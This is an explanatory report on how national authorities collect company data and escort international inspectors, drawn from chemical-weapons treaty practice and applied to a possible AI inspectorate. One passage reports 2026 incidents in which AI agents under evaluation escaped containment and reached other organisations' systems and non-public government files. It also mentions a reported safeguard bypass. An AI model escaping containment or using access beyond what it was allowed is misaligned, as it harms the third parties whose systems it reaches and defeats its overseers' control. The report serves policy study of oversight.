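# National authorities as intermediaries between AI companies and an international inspectorate

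## What is a national authority, and why would an AI treaty need one?

A national authority is the government office that acts as an intermediary between companies on a state's territory and an international inspectorate, a treaty body whose staff check whether member states keep their commitments. The best-known are those under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which requires every member state to have one. When international inspectors want to visit a chemical plant in Texas, they notify the American government, whose officials tell the company, accompany the inspectors and have legal backing if the company objects.

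In September 2026 the leaders of about twenty states asked the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could make verification possible for advanced AI too. No such institution exists, and as of December 2026 there is no known AI treaty with an inspectorate. Any account of national authorities for AI must therefore draw on chemical and nuclear practice, published proposals, and how governments treated outside testing of AI models in 2025 and 2026.

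### Why inspectors need a government behind them

A treaty is an agreement between states, so a company that makes pesticides or trains language models is not a party to it and generally has no obligations to the treaty body. The inspectorate has no police or criminal courts, and its staff cannot enter a factory without the consent of the state the factory is in.

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to report how many tonnes of a certain chemical its industry made last year. The ministry has to get that figure from the firms, so parliament passes a law requiring every firm above a certain tonnage to file a return with a designated office. That office checks the returns, adds them up and sends the total to the inspectorate as the state's formal report, called a declaration. Some months later, inspectors visit a plant to compare it with the declaration. National law obliges the manager to let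 them in, and if he refuses, a national judge issues the warrant or the fine. The inspectors bring the questions and the expertise but rely on the state for all compulsion.

Lawyers call domestic law of this kind implementing legislation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the CWC's treaty body, says such legislation matters so much in its field because inspections are intrusive and cover private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities. A defence minister can order the commander of an army depot to cooperate, but without such a law, a government can do little more than ask a private firm to do so.

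A state could also give inspectors their own right to demand a company's data or enter its premises, so an AI treaty would not have to route all access through a national office. That right would still depend on law the state had passed or accepted, and on someone local to enforce it.

### The chemical model

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, nearly every state in the world. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, is based in The Hague. Its permanent staff, including its inspectors, form the Technical Secretariat.

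The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules, ranging from warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use (Schedule 1), to substances such as phosgene, which industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3). States must declare the civilian plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set quantities, as well as many plants that make other organic chemicals. OPCW inspectors visit some of these plants to check that the work matches the declaration and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there.

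Governments can largely decide how to set up their National Authority. According to the OPCW, a state with little or no declarable industry may need only one or two people inside an existing ministry, while a state with a large chemical industry may run a standalone agency. Some National Authorities handle every part of the treaty themselves. Others act only as a liaison, while the customs service, the police and the industry ministry carry out the treaty's requirements.

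A national authority has three jobs, whichever body takes the role. It collects data from companies and turns it into the state's declarations. It hosts the international inspectors, which means receiving them, accompanying them and speaking for the state on site. It also enforces domestic law, making sure that a firm faces penalties if it hides a plant, files false returns or makes something the treaty forbids.

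Article VII of the CWC, the article on national implementation, requires each state to designate or establish a National Authority as its focal point for liaison with the OPCW and other member states. It leaves the office's structure and powers open. Separately, it obliges the state to pass criminal law against the banned activities. Descriptions of the CWC often say, wrongly, that Article VII sets up an office to perform all three functions described earlier.

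The reporting and hosting duties have a different origin. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework*, a planning guide for member states, includes a checklist showing which part of the treaty each duty comes from. Article VI, which deals with permitted uses of toxic chemicals, requires states to control declarable activities and make initial declarations about industry. The Verification Annex, the technical part of the treaty, requires them to make yearly declarations and receive inspections. It also requires them to grant inspection teams privileges and immunities, and to conclude a facility agreement (a standing agreement on how inspections at one site will run) for each Schedule 1 facility.

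All of these duties fall on the state as a whole, and the OPCW says explicitly that the National Authority need not be the only body that carries them out. A National Authority can therefore be a well-staffed regulator in one country and an office that does little more than forward correspondence in another. An AI treaty that copied only the sentence about a national focal point would produce a list of contacts. Its drafters would need to set out the duties to report and to admit inspectors elsewhere in the text, and parliaments would have to turn both into law.

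### What an AI inspectorate might check

AI has no counterpart to the chemical schedules, and governments have not agreed on what inspectors should look at, though there are three fairly obvious candidates.

An inspectorate could examine training runs, computing sites and model tests. A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data, often on many thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Inspectors could check whether a company had reported a run, or whether the run stayed below an agreed size. A large data centre has an address and uses a great deal of electricity, which makes it the closest thing in AI to a chemical plant. Inspectors could count the chips there or ask who was renting them. In a model test, specialists try to find out whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help somebody make a weapon. An inspectorate could run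 such tests itself or check that competent people had run them honestly.

The AI company, or the data-centre operator it rents from, holds the training logs, chip inventory and model that inspectors need. A government cannot declare these from its own files. It needs information from the company or operator, just as it needs information from a chemical firm to declare that firm's output.

Several incidents in 2026 are a reason to give inspectors access to AI models before release. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes three. OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a July evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation reached third parties' computers after a configuration error gave them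 internet access. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, though a government review later found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. All of these incidents happened during testing, so inspectors who examined only released products would have come too late. Australian officials cannot enter an American company and read its test logs, but American officials could if a statute allowed it.

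Governments have shown that they can make a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) act quickly. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. No international body could have ordered the suspension. But the episode also raised questions about what evidence the government had and how anyone could review its decision, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on national power alone.

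AI fits the chemical pattern badly in one respect. A chemical plant is in one country, while a company may build an AI system in one country, host it in a second and sell it worldwide, under different rules in each. One inspection might then need help from two or three national authorities. Delay would also do more harm, because nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once they have left the developer's control.

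### The September 2026 call and what followed

A group of AI experts had already proposed international verification for AI in 2025, when it urged governments to agree on "red lines" for the technology. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* identified the one concrete part of the proposal: a list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee both. The group left the details to governments.

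A group of governments took up part of this on 21 September 2026, when Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists its first signatories as leaders and ministers of 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and the president of the European Commission.

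The statement's signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

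Two details of the statement's wording bear on national authorities. The signatories direct their demand for mandatory testing at companies, but a company can bind only itself. Making a test mandatory for its competitors too would take a legislature and an office to enforce the law, and the statement mentions neither. The statement also says the proposed institution would "enable" verification, which could mean employing its own inspectors or coordinating national bodies that do the checking. Press summaries have tended to drop this ambiguity. Stanciuc (2026), for example, in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote of a body that would verify compliance.

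The statement is not binding. It creates no UN agency or testing regime and does not specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders also did not ask for a slowdown in AI development, which several heads of AI companies had called for that month, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

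The countries that had not signed the call matter more for any future inspectorate. As of 22 September, according to Stanciuc, they included the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. If inspectors can reach a company only through its government, an inspectorate made up of the call's signatories would lack the two most important national authorities and have few frontier developers to inspect. Britain's absence may be weaker evidence of its intentions, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

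Some of the absentees attended a meeting of about fifty participants held by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the leaders of Britain and Japan and the American treasury secretary among them, but nobody from China or India. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September statement and includes verification among the areas where results are urgent. Its backers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color reports that the evaluations would focus on malicious use in cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control over AI systems. The developers pledged to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down.

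Companies themselves signed the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. That objection is hard to dispute while the promised access for outside experts depends on each company's continued goodwill. Macron later proposed a firmer approach in a video message to a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in late November. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that agreement to the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would give governments with no frontier developer in their own country some domestic power over foreign developers, since they could bar those developers' products.

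At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had welcomed the September statement, asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it in place by the next year, with independent oversight, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The UN bodies he could build on, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, do not carry out inspections. The General Assembly established them in August 2025 to assess evidence and build agreement, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

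Agreement may come slowly because governments differ over what makes AI dangerous. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg describes the gap between developed and developing countries as the widest. The disagreement is also a practical problem for a national authority, which cannot send companies a reporting form until someone has decided what the form should cover. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. It is still undecided who will get which powers, but Biometric Update describes a rough division of labour emerging in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, independent evaluators verify, and national governments make the rules binding and enforce them.

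## How does a national authority get data from companies and pass it on?

The CWC specifies what governments must report but leaves them to collect the information from companies. Britain, India and the United States set up quite different offices to do this.

### What Article VII requires

The US government's Chemical Weapons Convention website reproduces all seven paragraphs of Article VII. Paragraph 1 deals mainly with criminal law. A state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state itself to do, and must pass penal legislation against it. It must also "not permit" such activity anywhere under its control, which would be hard to ensure if it never checked what its chemical plants were doing. Finally, it must extend its penal law to its nationals abroad, so that a chemist who helps a foreign government make nerve agent can be tried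 at home.

This last duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, so the treaty does not oblige a state to punish a company for what it does abroad. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (Government of India, 2000) goes further than this, applying to the foreign branches and subsidiaries of Indian companies as well as to Indian citizens.

Paragraph 2 requires states to give each other legal assistance, for example when a prosecutor in one country needs shipping records from another. Under paragraph 3, states must give the highest priority to people's safety and protecting the environment when they carry out their obligations. Paragraph 4 requires each state to have a National Authority, and paragraph 5 requires each state to tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted. The OPCW can then see whether a state has any such laws, but learns little about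 whether they are applied. In paragraph 7, states promise in general terms to cooperate with the OPCW and assist its Technical Secretariat.

Paragraph 6, on confidentiality, obliges a state to protect information that it receives in confidence from the OPCW. It does not mention information that a company gives its own government, so the company depends on national law for its protection.

Another part of the treaty requires the state to report industry data, and the state has to pass that duty on to companies by law. For over two years, the United States was required to give the OPCW industry data but had no rules in place to collect it. The treaty came into force on 29 April 1997, and the first industry declarations were due 30 days later. Congress passed the implementing Act in October 1998. In July 1999 the Commerce Department was still inviting comments on the Bureau of Export Administration's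 *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), the rules that would make companies file declarations.

### One plant's figures, step by step

Thiodiglycol is an ingredient of some inks and dyes and a precursor of mustard gas. It belongs to Schedule 2, the middle category of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Part VII of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), usually called the Verification Annex, sets two thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals. The state must declare any site above the lower threshold, and sites above the higher one, which is ten times as large, are also open to routine inspection.

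| Schedule 2 chemical | Declaration above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| PFIB and amiton, both toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

Suppose a British company plans to make 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2026. The British government must send the OPCW a declaration of anticipated activities by 2 November 2025, 60 days before the year begins. The declaration includes the periods when the plant expects to produce the chemical. If the company decides in June to make an extra batch, the government must declare that at least five days before work starts.

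Early in 2027 the National Authority serves the company with a notice under section 22 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) describes the process. The notice creates the legal obligation and sets the deadline. The company fills in a form in a secure online database, with many of its details already entered. It describes the site and each relevant plant, including the plant's maximum capacity. It then reports how much thiodiglycol it made, processed, consumed, bought and sold in the previous year, and how much it imported from or exported to each country. It does not have to reveal exactly how it purifies or distils the product. Someone with legal authority to sign for the company, and able to verify the figures, signs the form electronically.

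The company must also name its British suppliers and customers. Suppose it sold seven tonnes to a British ink maker. The ink maker may never have heard of the CWC, but if it turned all seven tonnes into something else, it consumed more than the one-tonne threshold and must make its own declaration. According to the guidance, the National Authority asks for these names so that it knows of every company involved.

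The National Authority now has two returns that should match on the seven tonnes. In its planning guide for member states, the OPCW recommends comparing company returns with other sources to find discrepancies before submission, and requiring declared sites to keep the records behind their figures. But it lists these as best practices, separately from treaty obligations, so a state could meet every deadline with figures that nobody had checked.

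The British authority reports the 12 tonnes to the OPCW in a declaration that names the site, and also includes them in a national total. Suppose three smaller British firms made 0.4 tonnes each. None of them reaches the threshold for a site declaration, but the authority still collects their figures because the UK sets no minimum quantity for the national total. It reports national production of 13.2 tonnes without naming the three firms. The American rules proposed in 1999 calculated national production from the returns of declared facilities, so the total would have excluded the output of these three firms.

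Most British returns are of this second, anonymous kind. In 2025, 253 organisations supplied figures for the national totals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Only nine made Schedule 2 site declarations, one made a Schedule 1 declaration and none made a Schedule 3 declaration. Another 66 declared plants making other organic chemicals, down from 153 in 1998.

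The national declaration for 2026 is due 90 days after the end of the year, on 31 March 2027. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) allows a state to submit confidential material either by hand, through a government representative, or through an encrypted system called Secure Information Exchange. The OPCW also provides software, released in 2020, that companies can use to send data to their National Authority and that National Authorities can use to assemble and encrypt declarations. Britain has its own database for companies and sends its declarations to the OPCW through Secure Information Exchange. It sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, 13 days early.

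The OPCW then sends questions back to the national authorities. The handbook has procedures for clarifying and amending declarations, and a separate annex on transfer discrepancies, which arise when two states report different amounts for the same trade. For example, Germany might declare importing three tonnes of thiodiglycol from Britain while Britain declares exporting four. The explanation may be innocent, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January. The British authority can ask the company for its shipping records and, if the return was wrong, send the OPCW a corrected page.

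At 12 tonnes the site is also open to routine inspection, whereas at eight tonnes the government would have declared it but the OPCW could not have inspected it under these rules. One year above the threshold keeps a site declarable for three years. Under the current American rules, set out in BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, a company that has since dropped below the threshold still files and enters a zero. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now runs the system.)

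Even with fixed thresholds, governments count differently, so two of them can send the OPCW honest declarations that do not measure quite the same thing. The British guidance gives the example of three plants on one site that make 50, 30 and 45 kilograms of a chemical with a 100-kilogram threshold. Britain requires a declaration because the total is 125 kilograms. The United States counts each plant separately, so the same site there would have nothing to declare. The cut-off for counting a chemical in a mixture also differs: it is a concentration of 10 percent in the United States and 1 percent in Britain. BIS gives the example of an American plant that handles 130 kilograms of PFIB in a mixture with a concentration of 8 percent, which the plant counts as zero.

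### Who sees the figures

In Britain, a company that hands over its output, capacity and customer list chooses one of four confidentiality grades for the information, from "not restricted" to "highly protected". The UK government tells companies to pick the lowest suitable grade and to reserve the top two for exceptional cases, such as a process awaiting a patent. Even the lowest grade does not make the information public. To release it, the OPCW would have to ask the National Authority, which would ask the company.

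Other member states can see part of a Schedule 2 site declaration on request. Under the Verification Annex, they can learn the site's name, owner and address, its main activities, and which scheduled chemicals it handles. They cannot use this provision to obtain its annual tonnages or production capacity, the figures a competitor would want most. A foreign government can therefore judge whether a plant looks suspicious, but has to rely on the OPCW to check the quantities.

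The United States withholds some information from the OPCW. Trading companies and undeclared sites must report their larger imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals to BIS, which adds them to the national totals but does not pass on the company-level figures. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex supports this practice by limiting the OPCW to the minimum information it needs. The drawback is that the OPCW cannot trace an odd figure in the total to a particular trader without asking the US government.

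### Three ways to organise the work

Britain's National Authority is a unit in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It deals with about 350 organisations a year, runs the database, sends the declarations and monitors compliance with the Act. Anyone who wants to make or use Schedule 1 chemicals needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. The department must report to Parliament each year on how the Act is working, so outsiders can see how many declarations Britain sent and when. A separate unit in the trade department handles export licensing.

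India's National Authority is a dedicated body with a chairperson and directors. The Government of India said it was needed because someone would have to collect data on time from industrial units "scattered all over the country". The Authority can order anyone to supply information on the relevant chemicals, and its enforcement officers can enter a site to check a return. It can also order a firm to close, or have its electricity and water cut off. These legal powers go well beyond those of the liaison office that Article VII requires.

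The Act puts India's National Authority (NACWC) under the control of the central government, which also hears appeals against its orders. Parliament passed the Act in 2000, but the government did not bring most of it into force until July 2005, and even then left out the sections that require companies to register and punish those that do not. An amendment in 2012 allowed the government to exempt some firms and set thresholds for registration. NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* confirms that the quantities that trigger a Schedule 2 site declaration are the same as the treaty's.

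The United States divides the work between the Commerce Department and the State Department, which serves as the US National Authority. Under the 1998 Act and Executive Order 13128, Commerce writes the rules for industry, collects company returns, checks them and adds them up. It then passes them to the State Department, which sends them to The Hague. Commerce also leads the team that accompanies inspectors at commercial sites, and it applies for a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. The Commerce rules don't cover the Defense and Energy Departments' facilities, and other agencies can opt out by notifying the National Authority.

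A single office gives companies one place to ask questions. It can also answer the OPCW faster, because whoever receives a query already has the return it concerns. A divided system lets a government use people who know the industry, such as those at Commerce, which was already licensing chemical exports. It also lets a military department protect secrets that it would not want to share with a trade regulator. Having a second department read the figures before they leave the country adds some protection.

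Dividing the work between departments makes the rules harder to coordinate. In 1999 the US Commerce Department proposed rules that partly overlapped with export rules it had already published, which required advance notice and annual reports for Schedule 1 chemicals. Its Bureau of Export Administration promised to remove the duplicates later. Meanwhile, the State Department was proposing separate rules on taking samples and on penalties, so a chemical company had to read documents from two departments to understand its duties.

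### What happens to a company that does not comply

Under British law, a company commits one offence if it misses the deadline without a reasonable excuse, and another if it knowingly gives false or misleading information. Both offences depend on a section 22 notice, which the National Authority can serve only on a company it knows about. This is another reason to make firms name their customers.

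In India, a firm that fails to file a required return faces a fine of up to 100,000 rupees, and up to another 100,000 rupees for each day the failure continues after a conviction. A court can also impose up to three years in prison. Anyone who obstructs inspectors or unlawfully discloses confidential company data, including an official, faces between one year and life in prison. Managers are personally liable for a company's offence unless they can show that they did not know about it or took all due care to prevent it.

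These penalties depend on the government's willingness to use them, because no Indian court can take up a case under the Act without approval from the central government or an authority it has named. If the offender is a state-owned firm or an important exporter, the government has to decide whether to expose a breach that would embarrass it abroad.

In the United States, the 1998 Act also allows the government to revoke the export privileges of anyone it finds to have violated the ban on chemical weapons, which could cost a large manufacturer more than a fine would. Breaches of the reporting and inspection rules carry separate administrative penalties.

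There is little public evidence of enforcement against companies that fail to report. The British report for 2025 mentions no prosecutions. It says that the UK met every international deadline and that the OPCW acknowledged first-class cooperation at all the sites it inspected. The lack of reported prosecutions may mean that companies obey the law, or that the office prefers to phone late companies rather than take them to court. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

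### Which AI data would need a law

None of these chemical laws covers AI companies, so a government with no equivalent of the section 22 notice for AI can only ask a frontier developer for data. Emergency orders serve a different purpose. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, which stopped a particular activity. A declaration requires regular figures from every developer, including those that have done nothing to attract attention.

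Going by chemical practice, a legislature would have to give an office the power to demand at least these things:

- the amount of computation used in each large training run, and the runs planned for the coming months
- the number, type and location of the chips a company owns or rents
- the names of chip suppliers, data-centre operators and large computing customers
- the results of internal safety tests, and reports of serious incidents

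The third item would serve the same purpose as the supplier and customer lists in the British form. A developer might understate a training run, but the data-centre operator would have its own record of the chips it rented out, and an authority that collected both returns could compare them. The developer would not have to disclose the model's weights or its training methods for this check, just as a chemical company declares its tonnage without revealing its whole process.

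The law would also have to specify how to count a training run split between two data centres, since each half may fall below a threshold that the whole run exceeds. The three plants making 125 kilograms pose the same problem, and leaving the counting rule in an AI treaty to national regulators could produce the same mismatch between countries. Annual reporting would also be too slow, because a run can begin and end between two reports. The chemical rule that requires notice five days before any additional production is a better model.

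Drafters would need to decide whether the duty applies to a company's operations abroad. If the law covered only domestic sites, a run by a developer's subsidiary in another country would be missed unless that country had its own law. India's chemical statute shows that a parliament can extend a law to subsidiaries abroad, although collecting the evidence would still require the other government's help. The penalties would also need rethinking, because a fine of 100,000 rupees would not deter a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The power to cut off a site's electricity would be a much stronger deterrent for a data centre operator.

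## What do national escorts do when inspectors arrive?

When OPCW inspectors come to check a declaration on site, an escort team of national officials meets them at the airport, stays with them throughout the visit and countersigns their preliminary findings. The escorts have to both help the inspectors do their work and protect the company.

This section returns to the imaginary British company that made 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol, enough to make its site subject to routine inspection. The days and times below are also invented, but the procedure comes from the treaty and from guidance that the British, Indian and American governments have written for companies and escorts.

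### The notification

The Technical Secretariat chooses which Schedule 2 sites to visit, and must do so without making the exact timing of inspections predictable. It can carry out at most two routine inspections a year at one site, but Schedule 2 sites in Britain have had one only every three to four years on average, according to the UK National Authority's guide for companies, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

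Suppose the OPCW's notification reaches London at 8 a.m. on a Monday. It lists the site, the type of inspection, the inspectors' names, and where and when they will land. Under the general rules of verification on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the British government must acknowledge it within an hour. The inspectors can be at the company's gate 48 hours after the notification, at 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Other kinds of plant get more notice and shorter inspections.

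| | Schedule 2 site | Schedule 3 site or other chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before inspectors reach the site | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Maximum length of inspection, unless both sides extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement | Yes, unless the state and the OPCW agree that they do not need one | Only if the state asks for one |
| Access to records | The state must provide it, as appropriate | If the state and the inspectors agree that it would help |
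| Access to the rest of the site, to clear up an ambiguity | The state must grant it, within set rules | As far as the state and the inspectors agree |

These rules come from the treaty text that the OPCW publishes. American companies can find the same notice periods and durations in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2021). A table in India's training manual for escort officers, NACWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, mistakenly limits Schedule 2 inspections to 48 hours, while the treaty and the manual's own text both give 96.

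A Schedule 2 inspection takes longer than a Schedule 3 inspection partly because inspectors have more to check. Declarations give total tonnages for Schedule 2 chemicals, but only a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, for Schedule 3 chemicals.

The British authority telephones the company as soon as it hears from the OPCW, then confirms in writing who is coming and what they will want to see. In India, according to NACWC, escort officers travel ahead to help the company prepare. American officials do this too if the company asks.

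By the time inspectors arrive, the British government can no longer reject any of them. Every state receives the OPCW's list of proposed inspectors in advance and has 30 days to turn any of them down, with or without a reason. A state can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes 30 days to come into effect and cannot remove anyone from a team whose visit the OPCW has already announced. Without this rule, a government could delay an inspection by objecting to a team member the day before.

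### Consent and warrants in the United States

The State Department would pass the OPCW's notification on to an American company, and BIS, at the Commerce Department, would ask whether the company consented to the inspection. BIS also leads the American escort team, known as the Host Team.

If the company refuses consent, the Host Team applies for an administrative warrant, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. This is a court order for a regulatory inspection, and officials can get one without suspecting the company of a crime. At a Schedule 2 site, the company's lawyers may have to consider the request and the government may have to find a judge within the same 48 hours.

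The treaty acknowledges that a state may have constitutional limits on searches and seizures, but only in its rules for challenge inspections, the short-notice visits that one state requests against another. Even there, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other way. A company's refusal does not release the United States from its duty to admit inspectors.

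Britain's national authority, UKNA, warns companies that failing to give inspectors sufficient access breaches section 25 of the Chemical Weapons Act and that they can be prosecuted for it. Its guidance does not mention asking for consent.

### From the airport to the plant

The inspectors land at Manchester at 8 p.m. on Tuesday. Britain has designated six airports as points of entry, while India brings every team in through Delhi. In both countries, if the inspectors need help reaching the site, the state must get them there within 12 hours of landing.

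The British escort team usually consists of two officials from the energy department and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. The lead inspector hands them the inspection mandate, which contains the OPCW Director-General's instructions for the visit. The escorts check its accuracy and the signature. The treaty forbids inspectors to go beyond their mandate, so both sides will refer to it if they later disagree about whether a request is relevant.

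The technical adviser and an inspector then check the team's equipment, which arrives in sealed bags, against the OPCW's approved list. The escorts can exclude anything that does not match its description or lacks the right documents. NACWC tells its officers to keep excluded items under joint seal and return them when the inspectors leave. The escorts may not go through the inspectors' papers, which have the same protection as a diplomat's.

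### Inside the plant

The inspectors arrive at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, and a company representative briefs them on the site, its activities and its safety rules. The treaty allows up to three hours for this, but British officials find that one hour is usually enough. They advise companies to take the briefing seriously, because the inspectors know little or nothing about the manufacturing process and a clear explanation can shorten the whole visit.

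The inspection itself starts at 9 a.m., so the 96-hour limit expires at 9 a.m. on Sunday. The inspectors could ask to work through the night, but UKNA says they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. They may begin with a tour, then tell the escorts and the company which areas they want to see and in what order.

Inspectors look at the reactors and storage tanks, and they also ask to see control rooms, disused plants, waste treatment, laboratories, the fire station and the first-aid room. The British checklist for companies includes the medicines on site and the qualifications of first-aiders. It doesn't include a reason, but one may be that a stock of nerve-agent antidotes would be unusual in a plant that makes ink chemicals.

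The inspectors may not operate anything themselves, so they ask the company's staff to open valves or measure stock. Someone from the company or the escort team takes any photographs the inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy. The inspectors can interview any employee, but only with representatives of the state present.

The escorts have the right to watch all of the inspectors' work. In India, section 19(4) of the country's chemical weapons Act requires an enforcement officer to accompany the inspectors, observe everything they do and clear up ambiguities. A state can ask for copies of the information the inspectors gather about its plant. The treaty's one limit on escorts is that their presence must not delay or hinder the inspectors.

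### The records and the samples

After the physical inspection, the inspectors use the company's accounts to check its declared figures. They calculate a mass balance, which compares the amount of the chemical entering the plant's stock with the amount leaving it.

The thiodiglycol plant made 12 tonnes last year. Its invoices show that it sold seven tonnes to the ink maker. Suppose its production records show that it used another three tonnes on site, its waste records account for half a tonne, and its stock rose by 1.5 tonnes. These add up to 12 tonnes, so the inspectors are satisfied. If the stock had risen by only half a tonne, one tonne would be missing. Somebody might have entered a delivery under the wrong date, or diverted the chemical to make mustard gas. At Schedule 2 sites, the inspectors check the three previous calendar years and the current year up to the day of the visit.

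Inspectors also take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, though according to UKNA this happens only occasionally and mostly at Schedule 2 sites. Company staff draw the sample while the inspectors and escorts watch, and the state can keep a duplicate. The inspectors analyse the sample on site where possible. If it has to leave the site, at least two OPCW-designated laboratories must test it.

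The treaty and the British guidance differ slightly on who decides whether a sample can leave the site. The treaty lets inspectors send samples from a Schedule 2 site to an outside laboratory if they think it necessary, and requires the state's agreement only at Schedule 3 and other plants. The British guidance describes removal as a last resort, "as agreed by the UKNA", without distinguishing between types of site. A company reading the guidance might think its government has a veto at Schedule 2 sites, which the treaty does not provide.

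### Facility agreements and managed access

A facility agreement can settle many practical questions before disputes arise. At a Schedule 2 site, the inspectors prepare a draft during their first visit, and the state and the OPCW have 90 days after the visit to conclude the agreement unless they decide they do not need one. The agreement follows a standard model and sets out how often and how intensively the OPCW will inspect, which areas are open to inspectors, how they can take samples and read records, and where confidential papers stay between visits. The company is not a party to the agreement, so it depends on its National Authority to negotiate well.

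Where there is no facility agreement, or it does not cover the point, the two sides fall back on managed access. This means negotiating what inspectors see, so that they can answer the compliance question without learning unrelated secrets. The OPCW treaty text sets out the rules in its chapter on challenge inspections, but applies them to routine visits too. Among the measures a state can take are:

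- removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers
- limiting the analysis of a sample to whether it contains scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products
- letting inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site

Under managed access, a state that hides something from inspectors must also make every reasonable effort to show that the hidden item or area is unrelated to the compliance concern. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

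### An argument over a locked building

On Thursday afternoon, the inspectors notice a pipe running from the thiodiglycol store to a locked building that the company has not declared. They ask to go in. The plant manager objects, because the company is developing a new pigment there and has not yet patented it.

The lead inspector puts the request to the head of the escort team. The treaty requires escorts to provide the clarification needed to resolve the ambiguity during the inspection. This site has no facility agreement, so the escort leader proposes managed access, in which staff clear away the laboratory notebooks and cover the control screens, and one inspector then follows the pipe through the building. The manager agrees, and within an hour the inspector has found that the pipe carries cooling water.

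If the manager had refused, the inspectors could not have forced their way in. They could have asked for photographs of the building, and would have had to tell the Technical Secretariat at once that they could not resolve the question. Their report would have included the question, any explanations the escorts had given, and copies of the photographs.

Disputes over interview questions follow a separate procedure. Suppose an inspector asks a chemist who the pigment's customers will be, and the escort objects that this is irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists that it matters, he submits the question to the state in writing, and the state replies. The inspectors can record any refusal, and the reasons for it, in their report's section on the state's cooperation.

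The escorts can restrict what the inspectors see, but they cannot stop them from reporting the restriction. If uncertainties remain, or the National Authority has not cooperated properly, the Director-General asks the state to clarify. If that fails, he must inform the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, without delay. By then, a disagreement about one building has raised the question of whether Britain is keeping its treaty commitments, which gives escorts a strong reason to press an uncooperative manager to comply.

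### Signing the findings

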